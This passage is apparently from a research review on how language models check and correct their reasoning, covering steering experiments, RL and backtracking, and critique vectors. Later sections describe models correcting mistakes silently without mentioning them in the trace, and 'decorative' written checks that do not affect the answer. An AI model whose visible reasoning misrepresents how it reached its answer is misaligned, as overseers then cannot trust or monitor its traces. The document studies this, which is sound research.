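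The hybrid's most-used categories fit this explanation. In the Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B pair, about 30% of the steering was towards "Answer Declarations", sentences that state the final result. In the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, "Step-by-Step Planning" made up about a sixth of the steering. Running the base model with the step-by-step instruction would show how much of the 76% is left.

### Backtracking and verification

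Even if RL teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, backtracking may not be one of them. For each reasoning model, the table lists the categories closest to checking or reconsidering, with the average share of tokens that its hybrid steered on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Categories in total | Closest to checking or backtracking | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 10 | none | 5.9% |
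| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 10 | none | 4.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 10 | none | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15 | none | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15 | Reevaluation Signals; Validating reasoning steps | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | Self-Checking; Result Confirmation | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5 | Metacognitive Markers | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15 | Verifying Intermediate Results | 23.4% |
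| QwQ-32B | 10 | Meta-Cognitive Check-ins | 22.7% |

The models with high recovery are exactly those without a category for checking. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B has the closest category, "Evaluating Options", which contains sentences comparing candidate explanations, such as "But this scenario is less likely". The vectors for these pairs mostly steered towards calculation, planning and stating results, so the 76% figure is evidence about ordinary step-by-step problem solving.

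The Open-Reasoner-Zero models may still check their work, even though the list has no category for it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, who trained the models, found responses with reflective phrases throughout training. A list of 10 or 15 categories covers the most common kinds of sentence, so an infrequent "Wait" may not get its own category. Also, the traces used to make the list came from MMLU-Pro, where many questions are not mathematical.

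The revised paper does show one hybrid that checks its answer. The problem asks for the largest value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid, built from Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, first gets 1. It then generates text saying that this seems too low, turns to checking the constraints by hand, and tries $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, which give the correct answer of 17. The base model alone gets the problem wrong.

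The researchers say steering induced this self-checking. But none of the six categories that steered the trace, which include "Performing Calculations", "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers", concerns checking. The base model may have checked the result on its own after steering led it to a suspicious number. That would support the idea that base models can already verify their results, but a single trace chosen for display can't show how often this happens or whether steering made it more likely.

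The distilled pairs and QwQ do have vectors for checking, and their hybrids used some of them often. In the QwQ pair on MATH-500, 18% of the steering came from "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins", a category that covers short phrases such as "Let me think" and "Wait, let me confirm". A model can write such a phrase without then checking anything, and benchmark accuracy combines the effects of every vector. The low recovery of these pairs could therefore mean that the base model can't check its work when prompted to, or that it can but another part of the hybrid fails.

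### A base-model direction that fails in the base model

The paper's title seems to conflict with *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, in which a direction from Llama-3.1-8B made the distilled model backtrack but not Llama itself. If the base model could already backtrack, steering it at the right moment should have made it do so.

The first version conflicted more with the other study, since it claimed that base models could carry out the reasoning patterns of distilled models. In the revised results, the hybrid of Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovers essentially nothing. Both studies now find that this base model doesn't behave like its distilled version when steered.

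They still describe distillation differently, one as repurposing old representations and the other as installing new mechanisms. Both descriptions can be right if the signal that precedes backtracking is already in the base model and distillation adds the response to it. Whether to call the result a new skill or a new use of an old one is partly a matter of definition.

Neither study rules out that a different vector could make base Llama backtrack. The backtracking direction is a difference of means, and the base model's later layers may not respond to it. The hybrid's vectors come from a search for directions that change the base model's next token. Such a search might find a direction that makes Llama write "Wait" even though the difference of means doesn't.

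It is also unclear whether RL only teaches a model when to backtrack, because the backtracking direction comes from a distilled model and the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids have no vector for backtracking. Repeating the direction experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B would connect the two lines of work. If RL only teaches when to backtrack, a suitable direction should make Qwen2.5-32B backtrack as well. The distilled Llama hybrid already includes a base-model vector for "Self-Checking". Adding only that vector, then counting the checks that follow and the errors they correct, would test whether the base model can check its own work.

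## Why reinforcement learning produces checking

Rewarding right answers can make checking more common if attempts that include checking succeed more often than attempts that don't. But RL only adjusts the probability of text the model itself produces, so for this to work, the model must already check its work occasionally.

### Reflection before any reward

Base models appear to reflect before RL. Liu and colleagues combined a keyword search with a judge model and found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested, which came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek families. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions, but its reflection did not necessarily correlate with higher accuracy.

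RL can improve a model's accuracy without teaching it to write "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models made by applying RL directly to base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the models still wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

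In Olmo 3 7B, the word became common during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which the developers included reasoning traces. Its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens, and RL later raised it from 4.9 to 12.4.

These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because a model can check its work without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* describes a replication of R1-style training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the human-sounding "Wait, wait".

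RL can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the model never wrote the word in about 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word probably didn't help the model in those traces, so losing it did no harm. The training recipe matters too, since the same recipe also failed to increase "wait" in Olmo 3, while the developers' own recipe increased it.

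Under the developers' recipe, "wait" also became a better sign of a mistake. The researchers gave Olmo 3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and measured how often the word appeared in the next two sentences. With an error, the rate rose from 47.1% before RL to 73.7% after RL, while with correct steps it rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%.

### The same reward with different starting habits

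Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much the starting model matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same 250 steps of RL on Countdown, the number puzzle used in the verification-circuit study. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did, and more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B.

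To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before RL. They also fine-tuned models on solutions with no reasoning and on solutions with placeholder text as long as the real reasoning.

| Llama's priming before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Empty reasoning or placeholder text | about 30–35% |
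| All four behaviours | matched or exceeded unprimed Qwen |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | same as with correct answers |

The placeholder result rules out longer responses alone as the explanation. Examples with wrong answers can still help because a failed solution can demonstrate how to search by trying a combination, comparing it with the target and trying another. RL can then teach the model which searches succeed. When the priming included all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

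Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four behaviours. After RL, this version performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on text with few of the behaviours improved little. However, Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets of documents, with explicit instructions to include the behaviours only in the first. Llama may therefore have learned partly from Qwen's way of reasoning.

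These experiments are good evidence that early habits can determine what RL achieves on Countdown, where checking an attempt is easy and useful, but weaker evidence about how often the trained models check. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. Lee and colleagues' model, trained from the same base model on the same puzzle, kept writing a verdict on every line.

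Judge models can also get such trends backwards. In a sample of 60 sentences from Olmo 3, labels from one of Kou and colleagues' judges showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during RL, while expert labels showed them rising from 1.3% to 15.9%.

### Sampling an answer and deciding whether to keep it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer a theory of how a single reward can teach a model both to solve problems and to check its solutions. They divide the model's behaviour into a sampling part, $\pi_{\text{sample}}$, which writes an attempt, and a decision part, $\pi_d$, which either stops or tries again. The same weights do both jobs, so the division is only a tool for analysis. A trace $\tau$ with $T$ attempts has probability

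$$P(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{sample}}(y_k \mid s_{k-1}) \; \prod_{k=1}^{T-1} \pi_d(\text{retry} \mid s_k) \; \pi_d(\text{stop} \mid s_T),$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th attempt with its reasoning, and $s_k$ is the question together with that attempt. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. RL then multiplies the gradient of the whole sum by the trace's advantage $A$, its reward relative to other traces for the same question:

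$$A\left[\sum_k \nabla \log \pi_{\text{sample}} + \sum_k \nabla \log \pi_d\right].$$

Both parts therefore receive the same signal. Suppose a model writes eight traces for one question, and every first answer is wrong. Four traces stop there. The other four try again, and two of them reach the right answer. Each of the two correct traces has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of −0.58. The average advantage is $(2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58)/4 \approx 0.58$ for the decisions to retry and −0.58 for the decisions to stop. Training therefore makes the model more likely to retry after a first answer like these.

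If the first answers had been right, retrying could only have done harm, and training would have favoured stopping. The model therefore benefits from distinguishing right first answers from wrong ones, and the probe studies suggest that its hidden states contain some of the information it needs to do this.

Supervised fine-tuning also trains the decision part, since it raises the probability of every token in the example, including phrases such as "Let me recompute". But Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning assigns credit badly. They compare it to the penalty that many RL methods impose when a model drifts from its starting point, but without a reward to counteract it. The penalty adds up over tokens, so an attempt of 300 tokens contributes about 300 terms and the decision after it contributes one.

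This doesn't isolate what makes RL different. Sampling tokens also outnumber decision tokens in the reward term, where every token has the same weight, $A$. In ordinary fine-tuning every token has weight 1, so within a single trace both methods divide credit the same way. A simpler difference is that RL trains the model on its own mistakes and makes it less likely to accept a wrong answer, whereas fine-tuning only trains it to copy someone else's trace.

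The derivation also depends on several simplifications:

- A trace consists of complete attempts separated by one-token decisions. In the experiments, the researchers identify decisions by whole phrases.
- The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.
- Nothing limits how far one update can change the model, although practical algorithms do limit this.
- Every token in a trace has equal weight, whatever the trace's length. DeepSeek's algorithm divides by length, so a right answer reached after a retry earns less per token than one reached directly.

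### A test on multiplication

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They then gave it 100 problems at each of several other sizes. The table shows the percentage it got right, with problem sizes in digits.

| Training | 3×3 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, no retries in the examples | 75 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
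| Fine-tuning, with retries | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

To explain the gap between the last two rows, the researchers estimated the probabilities that a first attempt is right ($p$), that the model stops after a right answer ($c$), and that it retries after a wrong one ($w$). If these stay constant across attempts, the earlier formula for an imperfect check gives an accuracy of $pc/(pc + (1-p)(1-w))$. Both models nearly always stopped after a right answer. After a wrong one, the RL model retried 40% to 60% of the time, even on the hardest problems, while the fine-tuned model almost never did.

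For 3×7 problems, the formula used by Zhao and colleagues suggests that RL's advantage comes mostly from better first attempts, although they conclude that it comes mainly from better decisions. The fine-tuned model got 4% of these problems right, so its first attempts can't have been much more accurate than that. Even with a retry rate of 60%, it would reach only about 9%. The RL model's accuracy of 72% implies that 51% to 61% of its first attempts were right. Retrying therefore added about 10 to 20 points, far less than the 68-point gap between the models.

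### Doubt with and without a visible error

The decision-sampling theory doesn't explain what prompts a model to retry. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two triggers. Correction is reactive when the model responds to a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive when it re-examines a step even though nothing in the trace looks wrong.

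GPT-5 served as the judge for identifying traces that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. "Precision" in the table is the share of proactive corrections made when the reasoning was wrong.

| Model | Corrected traces | Proactive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 22 | 14% | n/a |
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 24% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 22% | 15.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 731 | 35% | 37.3% |
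| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 680 | 31% | 23.9% |

About three in four proactive corrections targeted reasoning that was already right. Kim and colleagues argue that they are still valuable because a trace can go wrong without an obvious error to trigger reactive correction. The two R1-Distill models learned by imitation alone, so supervised fine-tuning can produce real self-correction, at least when the examples come from a strong reasoning model.

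The researchers also claim that uncertainty in a model's hidden states can't influence later steps until the model writes it down. This is too strong for a transformer, because later positions can read earlier activations through attention, as in Kumaran and colleagues' confidence experiments with Gemma. Writing the doubt down may still help, as with a second calculation, because it makes the doubt available to early layers.

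Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional expressions of doubt are enough for reasoning to converge. Let $H_0$ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. Suppose that, while uncertainty is above a threshold $\eta$, the model expresses doubt at each token with probability at least $\rho$, and each expression reduces uncertainty by at least $\delta$. The expected number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is then at most

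$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

With $H_0 = 3$ bits, $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2,900 tokens. But the theorem assumes the main point in dispute, that writing words of doubt reliably reduces uncertainty, and the proof also requires that no other token increases it. Low entropy means only that the model gives one answer most of the probability, and that answer may be wrong.

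Researchers cut off wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base at various points, added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the solutions recovered. Without the added sentence, solutions cut off 90% of the way through almost never recovered. The test included only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the added sentence would spoil a right one. It also didn't include a neutral sentence for comparison.

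A small amount of fine-tuning can also add or remove checking. One study trained several models on 800 of their own correct solutions, which they had written under instructions not to express doubt. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 16.7% to 10.0% in Qwen3-14B-Base. The study had no comparison group trained on 800 ordinary solutions, so some of the loss could come from the fine-tuning itself or from training on easier problems.

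Training on 800 reasoning traces that used "wait" an average of 77 times each improved accuracy by up to 2.6 times in Qwen2.5-7B and the Qwen3 base models, but reduced it in other models of similar size and initial accuracy. Before training, those other models had given words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" very low probabilities, which Kim and colleagues suggest made the habit of using them harder to learn.

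## Corrections that never appear in the reasoning text

A model can reach a wrong conclusion in its reasoning trace and still give the right final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) produced this mismatch by inserting arithmetic mistakes into traces. They conclude that reasoning-trained models can detect and correct a mistake without mentioning it in the trace. Counting uses of "wait", or sentences that a judge labels as backtracking, would miss such corrections.

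### A wrong trace and a right answer

For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace, ending with a miscalculation. The researchers placed this text at the start of the trace of the model being tested and let that model continue. A small verifier model then checked the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

In the paper's main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continues from there, finds ten eggs left to sell and ends its trace with $20. After the marker that closes the trace, and without mentioning the earlier figure, it writes out a solution in which 3 + 4 is 7, nine eggs remain and Janet earns $18.

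On GSM8K, three distilled R1 models recovered silently, giving a right answer despite a wrong trace, in roughly 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the mistake within the trace in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, they recovered silently in 41% to 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B, from the same distilled series as Qwen3-8B, corrected itself in writing much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. It recovered silently in another 20.1% of GSM8K cases. For MATH-500, the paper gives its silent recovery rate as 10.8% in the text and 5.8% in a table.

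Not all reasoning-trained models share the R1 models' low rate of written correction. In Kou and colleagues' experiments, Olmo 3 7B usually wrote "wait" soon after an inserted error once it had been trained with RL.

Phan and colleagues believe they are the first to document silent recovery, but Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) described something close to it in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They altered a number in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, none of them reasoning-trained, and let each model continue. Sometimes the model pointed out the error before reaching the right answer, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. When the wrong number appeared twice, GPT-4 pointed it out much less often, while the rate of silent recovery changed less. Yee and colleagues infer that separate mechanisms produce the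 two kinds of recovery. Phan and colleagues' experiment differs in that the model commits to a wrong conclusion before it recovers.

### Memory or a fresh solution

A model could recover because it memorised the answer during training. A test of this explanation used GSM8K problems that GPT-5 had rewritten with new numbers, names and settings. Silent recovery remained common in all four models, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. But the rewritten problems kept the original sequence of steps, so a model could still follow a familiar method.

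The model might also make little use of the trace and solve the problem again in its answer. To check this, Phan and colleagues removed the question in one test, leaving only the faulty trace, and in another made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also tried closing the trace immediately after the miscalculation. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems with a wrong trace and a right answer.

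| Model | Standard test | Rewritten problems | Question removed | Forced opening | Trace closed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 |

The models can recover without seeing the question, using only what is in the trace. They may still be solving the problem afresh, because the trace in the paper's example restates every number in the problem. A model can copy the 3 and the 4 and add them correctly without detecting that the trace gives their sum as 6.

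The forced opening made silent recovery less common in every model, so its usual rate depends partly on how closely the answer follows the trace. The opening is only a hint, though, and in the printed example the model still calculates everything from the start after writing it.

Closing the trace early raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 20% to 81%, which the researchers interpret as even stronger self-correction. However, the model then has to do nearly all the work in its answer, and grade-school problems may be easy enough for it to solve there. The paper doesn't report how often the models succeed after an equally short trace without a mistake, which would show whether the mistake made any difference.

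In the duck example, too, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B seems to solve the problem afresh in its answer. The paper shows the model's answers after a correct trace and after the faulty one, and both go through the same four numbered steps, including 3 + 4 = 7, in similar words. If the model normally repeats the whole calculation in its answer, repeating it here isn't a reaction to the mistake. The researchers could check this across the dataset by comparing how often answers repeat the calculation after correct and faulty traces.

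### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues argue that silent recovery has its own direction in the model's activations, which they call the critique vector. They ran each model on 1,000 GSM8K training questions, with and without a mistake inserted in the trace. Both final answers in each pair were right, even though one trace contained the mistake. To compute this vector at each layer, they averaged the activations over the final answer's tokens, then subtracted the mean for runs without the mistake from the mean for runs with it.

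Under the logit lens, the vector from layer 29 of Qwen3-4B promotes "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", and the vector from layer 57 of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B promotes "Wait", "however" and several Chinese words for "but". The main steering experiments used earlier layers, 21 and 44 respectively, so these lists may not describe the vectors used for steering. Ward, Lin and colleagues found that the words a backtracking direction promotes can depend on its layer.

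Adding the vector made the models somewhat better at finding mistakes in other solutions. On ProcessBench, where the model must find the earliest wrong paragraph in a mathematical solution, adding the vector raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers several kinds of logical reasoning, the gains were 1.3 to 7.3 points. Steering sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions, so part of its improvement on faulty ones may come from reporting errors more readily.

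The effect was larger when the models had to recover from inserted mistakes. To prolong the reasoning, the researchers added "Wait" whenever a model was about to end its trace. This alone improved accuracy, and adding the vector improved it further, however many times "Wait" was added. On the altered GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% before either change. Adding the vector raised accuracy to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just over 50%.

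In one of these traces, the inserted text contains the error 5 × 8 = 30. With steering, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B first accepts this, then writes "Wait" and corrects the result to 40. A vector built from silent recoveries can therefore also increase written corrections, as the fact that it promotes "Wait" would suggest.

The paper also reports gains on unaltered benchmarks, but they are less consistent than it claims. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained nothing on any of the four benchmarks, and two scores for other models fell slightly. The largest gain on GSM8K was Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9%, but that baseline is suspiciously low, because the same model gets about 96% of GSM8K problems right elsewhere in the paper.

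For comparison, the researchers steered with the input embedding of the word "wrong", which had no consistent effect. This may have been a much weaker intervention, since input embeddings are often shorter than activations in the middle of a network, and the researchers don't mention matching their lengths. They also didn't compare against random vectors.

### Recovery or unusual text

The critique vector comes from comparing paired runs, and only one run in each pair has GPT-5's opening, a false sum and an answer that contradicts the trace. The vector could partly represent any of these differences. A linear probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996 at the best layer. On GSM8K, separation was already strong in the first few layers, which suggests that the probe can rely on fairly superficial cues.

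To test this, the researchers applied the probe to runs with an inserted mistake and a wrong final answer. It labelled 64% to 68% of them as recoveries, compared with about 99% of the real recoveries. The researchers describe the lower figures as close to the 50% expected from guessing. Normal runs are a more useful comparison, because the probe separates them from recoveries almost perfectly and so should label almost none of them as recoveries. In about two thirds of the failed runs, then, a faulty trace was enough to trigger the probe without any recovery.

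They also trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, and it reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Every run contained a mistake, so the corruption alone can't explain the difference. But the probe used activations from the answer, when the recovered runs were already writing right answers that contradicted the trace and the unrecovered runs were writing wrong ones. The probe might detect correctness, as earlier probes did, or the contradiction. If the model detects the mistake before it answers, a probe at the end of the trace should predict recovery, but the paper doesn't include this test.

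Unusual text may itself make recovery more likely. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters in the text before a numerical error, all three of their models recovered more often. GPT-4 pointed out more errors, while Claude 3 Opus recovered silently more often. A model could be responding to signs that the text is unreliable without identifying which number is wrong.

### Recovery from a model's own mistakes

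When the models made their own mistakes, they hardly ever reached the right answer without correcting the mistake in the reasoning text. In ordinary runs, they gave a right answer after a wrong trace on at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems and 0.4% of MATH-500 problems.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast with inserted mistakes because they include all the problems the models solved without error. R1-Distill-Llama-8B ended with a wrong trace on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and 1.9 of those 17.5 points had a right answer. Its recovery rate from its own mistakes was therefore

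$$\frac{1.9}{15.6 + 1.9} \approx 11\%,$$

compared with at least 55% for inserted mistakes. The other three models recovered from 5% to 9% of their own wrong traces on GSM8K.

We should expect this gap between inserted mistakes and a model's own if the models solve each problem again. GPT-5 inserted mistakes into problems that the models can usually solve. A model's own mistakes occur on problems it has just failed, so a second attempt is likely to fail too. Real error detection could produce the same gap if a model struggles to recognise the mistakes it tends to make. Under either explanation, success with inserted mistakes is poor evidence that a model will catch its own.

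Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat the same mistake in a user's message and in their own reply. For example, a model might see "The answer is 3" as a user's answer to 1 + 1 or as its own. If $P_{\text{user}}$ and $P_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of right final answers in the two conditions, the "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

It averaged 64.5% across 14 models that were not reasoning-trained or had their reasoning mode switched off. On altered GSM8K solutions, these models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own reply.

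The gap was generally small in reasoning-trained models, and some were better at correcting their own mistakes. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 13% on altered GSM8K solutions and almost none on real errors from model-written solutions. But on trivial questions such as 1 + 1, its blind spot was 49%. Tsui counted right answers, so these results could include cases where a model recovered without writing a correction.

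Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though over 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics. Adding "Wait" after the mistake, without any training, raised the 14 models' average on the altered GSM8K solutions from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%. Each of these words also makes a model continue when it might have stopped. Tsui didn't test a neutral word, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from continuing alone.

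Tsui also computed a direction from the difference in activations between the two conditions at the last token of the mistake. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the user condition raised its accuracy on altered GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism.

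A similar effect could help the R1 models recover from errors after their traces end. The marker that closes the trace might lead the models to treat it more like someone else's work. A simple test would be to measure the activations along Tsui's direction before and after the marker.

Models rarely catch their own mistakes, even when the mistakes are presented as someone else's. Tsui took errors that two small instruction-tuned Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as a user's. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, although some successes may come from having a second attempt.

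### Reversals in a model that reasons without text

Some language models do their reasoning in hidden states and write only the answer. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one of these, Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers process the input, the next four run repeatedly, and the last two produce a prediction. If $R$ is the repeated block and $C$ the final part, then

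$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i)),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after loop $i$.

Huginn's developers randomly varied the number of loops during training, so the final layers learned to work with hidden states from different depths. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection*, a 2026 paper that builds on Huginn, adds that each training update adjusted the model through only the last eight loops. Neither account mentions RL or training on another model's reasoning traces.

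Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded its leading answer after each of 30 loops. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three loops in a row, a different one later led for at least three, and the later one was the final answer. One question says that starfish aren't fish and asks how to classify them. Huginn's leading answer is first "fish", then "echinoderm".

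Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and 52% of them ended on the right answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in those without, but the paper doesn't specify whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. If 52% is the accuracy of all cases with a reversal, a 34-point difference would put accuracy in the other cases at 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference would put it at about 39%, which is more plausible.

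This comparison doesn't show that reversing caused the higher accuracy, because the two groups may contain different kinds of questions. The researchers had the model's prediction at every loop, so they could have compared the answers before and after each reversal on the same question.

The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. This option accounted for 72% of reversals, the second closest for 22% and the least similar for 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so none of the reversals counted were away from a right answer. Either there were no such reversals or the table excludes them, which would hide any harm that reversals do. The chance level for the closest option is one in three, not the 25% given in the paper, but 72% is still far above it.

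Huginn's predictions kept changing for 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they had nothing to do with the question. When none of the options was right, its predictions remained uncertain throughout.

A change in the leading answer may not mean that the model has found an error. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary transformers also often form a rough guess in early layers and refine it in later ones. Cui and Ye observed the reversals without intervening on them, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban network, where flipping a signal prevented the network from abandoning its plan.

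Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step calculation in the same Huginn model and found little evidence of it. For a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, they expected the intermediate result, 6, to become likely before the answer, 7, but both became likely in the first few loops. In most examples the two results swapped ranks around the sixth loop. This could be a sign of re-evaluation, but the researchers left that question for future work.

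These findings may not apply to other models that reason without text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) distinguishes models that repeat layers, such as Huginn, from models that feed hidden states back in as extra tokens, such as Coconut and CODI. The distilled R1 models do neither and run each layer once per token, so they have less computation to change an answer before writing the next word, although they can use earlier activations through attention.

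Huginn's silent reasoning is also weak. When Lu and colleagues made it answer GSM8K problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and loops beyond 32 didn't help. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under more flexible marking.

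## Whether written checks affect the answer

A model can correct a mistake without writing the correction down, and it can write out a correct check that doesn't affect its answer. Researchers usually look for checks that have no effect by altering a step in the trace, making the model answer, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much each sentence of a trace affects the model's confidence in its final answer. They cut the trace just after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model reached with its full trace. Then they repeat the measurement after shifting the numbers in the sentence by one, two or three. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it instead.

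A check may add nothing when the earlier working is sound but rescue the answer when it isn't. The researchers therefore make the comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in all of them altered. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the two effects,

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\bigl|P_1(s) - P_1(s')\bigr| + \bigl|P_0(s) - P_0(s')\bigr|\Bigr),$$

where $s$ is the original step, $s'$ is the altered one, and $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities of the final answer with the earlier steps intact and altered. The probabilities in this example are invented.

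| Earlier steps | Original check | Altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score is $(0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21$. This check makes little difference when the working is right but a large one when the working is wrong. If both differences were 0.002, the score would be 0.002, and the researchers would call the check decorative.

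On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The study covers eleven models, both reasoning-tuned and general-purpose, and doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size. On AIME, steps from the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

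The score does help identify steps a model can do without. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and prompted it with the rest. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps instead. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own pruned traces shortened its reasoning on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, to about 67% of the original length, though the paper calls it a 66% reduction.

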